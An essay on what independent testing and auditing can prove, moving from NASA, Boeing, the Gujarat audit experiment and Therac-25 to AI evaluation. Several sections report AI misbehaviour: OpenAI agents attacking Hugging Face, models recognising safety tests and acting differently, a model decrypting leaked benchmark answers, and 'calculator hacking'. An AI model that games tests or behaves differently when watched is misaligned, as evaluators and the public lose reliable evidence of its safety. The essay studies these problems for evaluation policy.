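A NASA document made a much bolder claim, putting the benefit of the agency's independent checking at $1.6 billion. *Rocket science and big money*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that NASA got this figure by multiplying the $19 million it spent on this checking in 2006 by an assumed return of 83 to 1. The result is nearly a tenth of the agency's whole budget for that year, which is a reason to doubt it.

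Comparing NASA projects that had independent checkers with those that did not would also be misleading. Each year the agency chooses the software projects with the greatest likelihood of failure and the worst potential consequences for independent verification and validation (IV&V), according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a notice about an inspector general's review. The checked projects might therefore fail more often than the others even if the checkers do excellent work.

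Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by setting up comparisons themselves. Page compared two satellite projects at Goddard that had an independent team, which took about 15 per cent of the development effort, with two earlier projects that had none. He set targets in advance, such as halving the share of errors found after acceptance testing began. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*, another study for NASA, compared two groups developing software, only one of which had independent checkers. But with one or two projects on each side, a single gifted programmer could make as much difference as the checkers. Nobody seems to have run a comparison big enough to show how much independence adds for the same money.

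### Boeing's employees and the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The United States allows its aviation regulator, the FAA, to appoint a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing therefore paid many of the people checking its aircraft for the government.

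In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the pilot's result. The committee also described several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the regulator failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential "undue pressure".

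Boeing's testing also had a gap that had little to do with pressure. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, reported that the company had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without simulating the sensor fault that might set it off, so the pilots in the simulator did not face the several alarms that the same fault would cause in a real cockpit. An outside tester might well have started by simulating that fault.

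This is strong evidence that someone with formal authority to act for the public can know about a danger and still keep quiet. It is weaker evidence that delegation makes aircraft less safe in general, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and nobody knows how many faults those employees caught.

### What the DevOps surveys measured

The best-known evidence against separate testers comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that surveys people who develop and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, summarises four years of surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Teams performed better when developers wrote and maintained the automated tests, but there was no correlation between performance and having a testing department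 or outside contractor do most of this work.

They also asked who had to approve a change before release. Teams that needed approval from outside the team, for instance from a committee of managers, took longer to release changes and to recover from failures, and their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Microsoft's managers could have cited all these findings to support merging their testers and developers.

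But the surveys are correlational. Good programmers may write their own tests and also release quickly, without the first causing the second. The researchers recruited people largely through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so companies interested in these methods were probably over-represented.

DORA also defined "performance" in a particular way, combining how often a team released software, how quickly a change reached users, how fast the team restored service after a failure, and what share of its changes caused one. Suppose a team releases 1,000 changes in a year and only one fails, but it grounds airlines around the world, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. The team's failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which would look excellent in the survey. DORA's results are a good reason for a shop to let developers test its website, but they are little help in deciding whether an outsider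 should examine software that can do great harm by failing once.

### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

A second pair of eyes is most useful when it misses different things from the first. Engineers once hoped to get this benefit automatically through *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs from one specification and the system follows the majority. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input only

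1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 time in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming target. It had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs.

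The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst gave a wrong answer on fewer than one input in a hundred. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail on the same input about 126 times, given their individual failure rates, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, though they had not copied from each other. Some of the shared failures involved awkward geometry, such as points lying in a straight line. The 1, 2, 3 case in the triangle program goes wrong for the same reason, and two testers who had never met could easily both overlook it.

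Writing the programs separately still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.05 per cent if their failures had been independent. When only one of the two failed, comparing their answers would usually have revealed a problem. A mistake in the specification would have been worse, because all 27 programs would have followed it and the researchers would have marked them correct.

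The experiment had students write programs, so its numbers don't carry over to AI evaluation, though its reasoning does. Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous ability 10 per cent of the time. A developer might multiply the two figures to get a 1 per cent chance that both miss it, but this assumes their misses are independent. If both learned elicitation from the same papers, and the abilities they miss are the ones those papers don't cover, the true figure could be close to 10 per cent, even if the evaluators have separate owners and finances. A customer paying for a second opinion would do better to choose an evaluator with different training and methods, even a slightly less skilled one.

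Language models have revived the old idea by making programs inexpensive to write. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification. However, 27 programs from one model are likely to have more in common than those of 27 students, because they all come from a model trained on the same data.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

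A much better experiment, from a different industry, tested whether it matters who pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that may pollute heavily have to submit an environmental audit every year, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, picked at random.

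The ordinary system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate if caught filing false reports. Yet plants could buy a report for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors hadn't taken them.

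| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that the auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
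| False reports that a plant met the standard | 29% | About 6% |

Technical staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers ranked the auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

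In the ordinary audits, suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit, where a plant can pass without looking too good to be true. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

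Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant was not choosing and paying them. The improvement therefore wasn't simply a result of honest firms preferring the new system. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that professional standards or good character are enough to protect an auditor's judgement.

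The experiment can't show that payment alone made the difference, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and re-checks together. Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor who is paid from a central pool, and re-checks do little if auditors can still win contracts through a reputation for leniency. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

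False reports were fairly easy to recognise in Gujarat because everyone agreed on how to measure the pollutants and the limits were already law. But when an AI evaluator understates a danger, a second evaluator may have trouble showing that the first was wrong. That makes it easier to slant a report, and probably makes it more important that the developer doesn't choose who writes it.

### Six days and $400,000 of credits

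METR took no fee for its inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Three investigators worked for six days, so the free use was worth about $22,000 per person per day. Few non-profit groups could pay that themselves.

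Three people could not have read all the material in six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. The three gave most of this material to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could of the roughly 1,000 pages of analysis it produced.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5 per cent of the agents involved were copies of it, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

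Ordinary errors were easier to find. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When METR had a second copy of the model review the case, the copy wrote that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The two copies were less independent of each other than Knight and Leveson's students, who were different people.

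TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, had himself called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. TNW also pointed out that the same company provided the tool, funded the work and was its subject. METR argues that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI, which is surely right. A partial remedy would be to have both people and another developer's model read the same random sample of the transcripts. OpenAI might refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

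OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the terms. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why, and OpenAI chose which dates to examine. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the company's safeguards worked, or whether its response was adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR wrote that, apart from cuts disclosed in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

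In a footnote to the report, METR explained that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Even without a fee, METR had a reason to be gentle, like an auditor in Gujarat who wanted the plant's next contract. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since few auditors would.

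The inquiry still improved on the evidence OpenAI first provided. OpenAI began with about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out in draft reports what this selection might miss, and OpenAI later shared nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simpler search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their sources. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An insider could have done the same check, but outsiders who were going to publish had a stronger reason to insist on it.

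A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted the kind of access the NTSB has. The comparison is useful because the NTSB also relies on manufacturers for technical help, but doesn't let them decide what it investigates or edit its findings.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Two policy researchers have proposed an arrangement for AI much like the one in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the developer or by assessors the developer chose. A federal clearinghouse would instead accredit auditors, oversee them, and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system.

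Neutral assignment is the most promising part. If the developer can't choose its auditor, an auditor gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. But Gujarat had around 40 audit firms, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Only a few groups can evaluate the most powerful AI models, and an expert on pathogens can't replace an expert on break-ins. The clearinghouse might often have only two suitable candidates, one of which had recently worked for the developer.

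A clearinghouse funded by developers' fees would be a weaker version of the Gujarat pool. The researchers in Gujarat raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment didn't test a pool that the audited companies pay for. A few AI developers would probably provide most of the clearinghouse's income, and any of them could threaten to leave after a harsh report. Plants in Gujarat also risked closure if they didn't submit an audit. An opt-in scheme would need a comparable penalty for developers that stayed out, such as the loss of government contracts.

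Others have suggested ways to weaken the link further. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes barring industry money from funding the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently run fund, but adds that money isn't enough without rules for the whole profession.

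The clearinghouse's four main recommendations don't include re-checks, though they probably should. Government oversight of the auditors could include them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the question because her firm sells accredited AI assurance. For its re-checks, Gujarat used engineering colleges that would never audit the plants in the experiment. For AI, the second auditor that Brundage and colleagues suggested could repeat a random share of the tests.

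Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. The Gujarat formula rewarded agreement with the re-check, which works if the re-check is right. If two AI evaluators share a blind spot, both would be paid for missing the same problems. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. The clearinghouse could plant behaviours, as in auditing games, and base part of the fee on whether the auditor finds them.

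Its relationship with the government may also cause trouble. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so it proposes that private auditors do the technical work. But a federal body would still accredit those auditors and assign their work, and a president who wanted to protect a favoured company or punish another could try to influence those decisions.

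### What the auditor is asked to examine

Even an honest auditor is of limited use if the terms of the audit direct her to examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It is reasonable to require any scheme to avoid all three failures.

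The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The required audit compares how often a tool favours applicants of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. It need not test whether the tool treats disabled or older applicants fairly, or whether it can identify good employees, so a tool that picks people at random could pass.

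METR's inquiry did better on the first condition than many audits would, because it examined a serious incident in detail while the evidence was fresh. It did less well on the third, because the seven questions let OpenAI show that it had allowed an outside investigation but did not cover its safeguards or its own response. A different funder would not have changed that unless it had also insisted on a wider set of questions.

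The clearinghouse could meet the third condition more easily, since it could write the terms of each audit as well as choose the auditor. If it let the developer write the terms, its auditors might not be allowed to examine the safeguards, even if they had nothing to fear from reporting a faulty one.

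## What can passing a test prove?

Suppose an honest auditor examines the right system, tries a thousand cases and finds nothing wrong. Her client wants to know how it will behave in the next million. Software engineers have worked on that question for half a century, and their answers are fairly discouraging. Whether those answers also hold for AI depends on how much a language model resembles the programs the engineers had in mind.

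The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". He knew he was exaggerating. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, he allowed for exceptions, such as a program with so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. If the triangle program accepts only sides from 1 to 100, it has a million possible inputs, which a computer can test in moments. If it accepts any whole number that fits in 32 bits, a common size in computing, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 2.5 trillion years. The tester therefore has to choose a sample, and her tests can't rule out bugs on the inputs she leaves out.

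Dijkstra preferred to prove mathematically that a program was correct. But *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. A proof that the triangle program meets its specification would also prove that it calls 1, 2, 3 "scalene", even though those lengths can't form a triangle. For a language model, nobody has a formal description of "harmless" to prove anything against, so evaluators have to rely on samples of its behavior.

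### The rule of three

Suppose a program has the same chance, p, of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester with a clean record can ask how high p could be before that record became surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent:

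(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But if it were above 1 per cent, the tester would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures.

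Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 of these operations without accidentally cutting a bile duct has shown only that the accident probably happens in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

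Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how much longer a program would keep working. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T ÷ (T + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, then, has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. The observer can be more confident only if she has other grounds, such as a very simple design or a long record with similar products. Developers of the most advanced AI models can't offer much of either.

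Both calculations require the trials to represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, because people use it differently. The rule of three also requires independent trials, and AI evaluators can easily break this condition. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions ten times each and sees no failures. If the model's failures depend mostly on the question, she has little more information than 100 trials would give, and her upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3 per cent than to 0.3 per cent.

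### An airliner and a chatbot

The best-known target for safety-critical software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a figure from civil aviation. For hours of running, the rule of three gives

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours,

or some 340,000 years without a failure. The target is not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system which only just met it would still have about one chance in ten of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

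Running several copies at once shortens the test but can still leave it impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought few projects could afford more than ten copies.

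They also considered whether testers could keep finding and repairing faults until the trend in reliability pointed to the required level. For six experimental programs, they extended the trend to estimate how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and relied on the assumption that a trend seen in ordinary programs would continue at reliability levels where nobody could check it.

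Aviation did not wait for proof that its software was as safe as required. Littlewood and Strigini later paraphrased the approach of DO-178B, the software standard at the time, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Their paraphrase describes a real choice, though some people called it a caricature. If nobody can show that a system meets a safety requirement, a government can forbid the system, allow it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement. Littlewood and Strigini thought that accepting a weaker requirement should be a political decision about acceptable risk.

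For a chatbot, the numbers are less extreme. After 1,000 clean runs, a model may still fail 0.3 per cent of the time, which would mean

0.003 × 1,000,000 = 3,000 failures in a million uses.

A shop might accept 3,000 clumsy answers about refunds. It would be harder to accept 3,000 answers that helped someone make a poison.

Evaluators can greatly lower the upper bound on a failure rate when trials are short and a computer can grade them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes three million trials without a failure, which is now feasible for single replies. This gives AI evaluators an advantage over aircraft engineers, but they lose it when they test an agent that works for a day at a time. Three million trials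 would then take more than 8,000 years of running time, though many copies of the agent could run in parallel.

This arithmetic doesn't cover attackers, who choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure and can keep trying. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even a failure that never appeared in a million ordinary conversations may be easy to cause on purpose. Software security testers have always had the same problem.

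They would also recognise a difficulty with tests for dangerous abilities. If an evaluator tries 1,000 times to get a model to break into a server and never succeeds, her upper bound on its success rate applies only when the model is used with her prompts and tools. A more skilled evaluator might succeed half the time with the same model. Dijkstra's remark fits these tests well, since a single success shows that the model has the ability but no number of failures can rule it out.

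### When nobody knows the right answer

Counting clean runs also depends on somebody noticing the failures. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs as "non-testable" if they had no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the output is correct, or if using the oracle was too difficult in practice. Examples include programs written to find an answer that nobody knows and programs that print far more output than anyone can check. One of her suggestions was to have someone else write a second program for the same job and compare the results. But Knight and Leveson's students showed four years later that two programs can agree and both be wrong.

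So the oracle problem predates AI evaluation. But Weyuker's programs generally had a right answer, even if testers couldn't determine it. Sensible people who have all the facts can still disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was manipulative, or whether an agent should have stopped to ask permission. More computing power won't settle that, and someone has to decide which answers count as failures before a failure rate means anything.

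Once someone has decided, the remaining errors of the grader fit into the rule of three. Suppose a grading model catches a share s of the failures and the rest pass as clean. The bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n).

If the grader catches half the failures, 1,000 clean runs give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3. If it catches none, they give no bound.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same limit in software testing. By then, faster and cheaper computers let engineers simulate enormous amounts of testing, so the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to whether the oracle and the test equipment could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that many people had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit to what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the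 system and on how much evidence someone can afford to collect. Meanwhile, requirements were getting stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B, a reactor from twenty years earlier.

### Answers that vary and models that change

Varying answers, which people often name as the main difference between language models and ordinary software, change the statistics less than they seem to. Butler and Finelli treated the failures of perfectly predictable programs as random events because the inputs arrive unpredictably. A model's varying answers add a second source of chance, and the same formulas cover both.

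A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single pass proves less than it does for ordinary software. If the triangle program answers 3, 4, 3 correctly once, it will do so every time. But a model that answers a question wrongly 1 per cent of the time has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 repeats without a mistake. Testing every possible input once would show whether a small program is correct, but could still miss errors in a model. Timing faults can make ordinary software vary too, but programmers can usually remove them.

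Model updates are a more serious obstacle, because every trial in the calculation has to involve the same system. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from four models in one OpenAI series, which the company had used over about eight months. An evaluator who needs a year to collect enough clean runs will finish after the model has been replaced.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily serious, so running without failure before the repair doesn't prove that the program is reliable afterward. Engineers reduce this risk by making small changes to designs they already trust. Retraining a model carries the same risk, but evaluators have no agreed way to tell whether a change was small.

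A developer might appeal to its record instead. For someone who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini gave the chance that a method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts as

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

If a company's last eight models all proved safe, the ninth would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe too. That's a poor guarantee if failure would be a disaster, and it holds only if the ninth model is like the other eight.

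The record still has some value, and is most useful for problems that somebody has already seen. When Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave in 20 ways, their method was on average no better than guessing that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In many categories little had changed. But an earlier model in the series had brought a new form of cheating, "calculator hacking", which a forecast based only on known problems would have missed.

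### Tests that wear out

Every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it can't find, much as a pesticide leaves behind the insects that resist it. The American consultant Boris Beizer called this the *pesticide paradox* in the 1990 edition of *Software Testing Techniques*. A team that reruns the same tests for years will see them pass increasingly often, partly because it has fixed all the bugs those tests could detect.

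Even fresh tests bring smaller gains as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures for a military command system whose testers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running, so removing one made almost no difference.

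*Saturation* is one of two ways AI benchmarks wear out. The best models get nearly every question right, so their scores no longer show which is better. This resembles Beizer's paradox. A saturated benchmark still has some use, because a sudden fall in a model's score would show that something had gone wrong.

*Contamination*, where a model has seen the answers or can find them, does more damage than a test wearing out. A worn-out software test still shows that a program handles the inputs tested, such as 3, 4, 3, but a memorised answer to a benchmark question shows little about how a model would handle a similar question.

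Models that can search the web may not even need to memorise the answers to a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, whose answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and public code sites. In some cases the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Software testers in Beizer's day did not face this problem, because a program like the triangle exercise in Myers's book could not look up its own test cases.

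### Systems that behave differently under test

All the calculations so far assume that a system fails as often in use as it does under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of deliberately making diesel cars that behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. Software in the cars detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

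The laboratory readings were accurate, but more of them would only have made regulators more confident in a false conclusion. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and real-world readings by fitting cars with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. A language model might come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. During training, developers reward it for behaviour that their graders approve of, often in situations that resemble tests, so it may learn to behave well in those situations and less well elsewhere. Its training data also include a great deal of writing about AI evaluation, which may help it recognise a test. Investigators could not find this behaviour by reading a model's code, as they could with Volkswagen's software.

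In 2026 researchers found that leading models often recognise safety tests as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reported that, in Anthropic's own audits, this recognition influenced the company's newest model more often than its recent predecessors. The effect on behaviour varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively reported that one model cheated much less when told it was in a benchmark, while *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

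Hsu and Arnesen found that models don't always behave better under test, so evaluators can't even treat a bad result as a minimum estimate of the danger. They also found that what a model thought a test was for affected its behavior more than whether it had been told it was being tested. An evaluator who only counts how often a model mentions being tested therefore can't tell how far to adjust her results, or in which direction.

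The Volkswagen kind of error weakens the evidence from a clean record the most. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 1,000 clean runs, only 100 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the runs set no upper bound, however many the evaluator adds. She usually won't know how many tests the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

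Testers can adjust their statistics when answers vary or there is no reliable way to check them, but they have no correction for a system that responds to being tested. The history of software testing therefore helps least with this problem. Measuring in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did, is still a good remedy.

Williams and colleagues tested a new model before release under conditions close to real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as models do in real traffic. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became much more or less common after release. The method had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual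 collection of difficult prompts did so in 7.

It also badly underestimated calculator hacking, predicting it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the real service, so even replaying real conversations did not fully reproduce real use. Ordinary conversations also contain few attempts to build a weapon, and Williams and colleagues would keep the traditional tests for rare and severe dangers.

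An outside evaluator would find this kind of road test hard to arrange. The West Virginia researchers needed a car, some equipment and a public road. The AI equivalent requires recent conversations from real users, which OpenAI acknowledges developers usually can't share because they are private. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of chats, and the forecasts were weaker but still of some use.

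## What made testing rules binding, and what is doing so for AI evaluation

Software testing rules gained force when someone with power over the developer adopted them, usually a customer who could withhold payment or a regulator who could keep a product off the market. IEEE 829 set out what a test plan should contain, but its publication didn't oblige any company to write one. Judges could have enforced testing rules by holding careless testers liable, but they seldom did, and an attempt to license software engineers attracted very few candidates. Outside AI evaluators also depend on the developer's cooperation when they want to replay real conversations through a new model, because they have to ask the developer for the conversations and the developer can refuse.

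### Rules written into contracts

In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued DOD-STD-2167, a standard for contractors who developed software for the armed forces, and in 1988 it issued a revision, 2167A. Each became binding only when an official cited it in a contract. After that, a contractor who skipped the test plan had broken the contract. Under 2167A, contractors had to deliver a test plan, descriptions of the test cases and a report of the results. MIL-STD-498, which replaced 2167A in 1994, also barred anyone who had written a component's code or detailed design from taking charge of its final tests.

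Civilian agencies had less to enforce. The 1983 federal guideline that Gelperin and Hetzel took as the start of their fourth period was only advisory.

The Department of Defense went furthest with compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. It wanted its new software written in a single language, Ada, and expected contractors to use compilers that had passed an official suite of several thousand test programs. Certificates expired and the suite kept changing, so vendors had to have their compilers retested. This was close to a compulsory benchmark, though a compiler that passed could still be slow. The testing worked largely because Ada had a detailed written definition, which settled what each test program should do, and AI evaluators have no comparable definition of a safe model.

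Contractors complained about the paperwork, and the rules lasted only as long as the Defense Department wanted them. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed forces to prefer commercial standards and to use military ones only with special permission. The department cancelled MIL-STD-498 in 1998. It had been able to set terms for contractors because hardly anyone else was buying missile software. A government that buys access to a language model is one customer among many, and a developer that dislikes its terms can sell to others.

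### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died from the effects. The best-known account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 paper, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

Earlier Therac models had separate hardware that blocked the beam if the settings were wrong. AECL left much of this out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software missed the correction and the patient received a far stronger beam than intended. AECL could not reproduce the fault at first. The hospital's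 physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising the correction until they were fast enough.

Another fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. During set-up the program kept adding one to a counter, and it skipped a check on the machine's position whenever the counter stood at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The danger arose if the operator pressed a button at that moment. A tester who pressed it 100 times at random would have missed the fault with a probability of

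(255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 68 per cent.

Leveson and Turner found that AECL had done little testing of the software by itself and mostly tested the complete machine. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a basis for the figure.

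AECL also reviewed the accidents badly. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should test and analyse the parts of the software separately, because tests of the whole system were not enough. They also concluded that fixing one bug after another would not make such a machine safe.

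The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not examined the software before the machine went on sale, and American hospitals did not have to report accidents with medical devices at the time. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective. AECL had to propose a repair plan, and the FDA sent it back several times with questions about how the company would test the changes. The final version, in 1987, included independent hardware protection.

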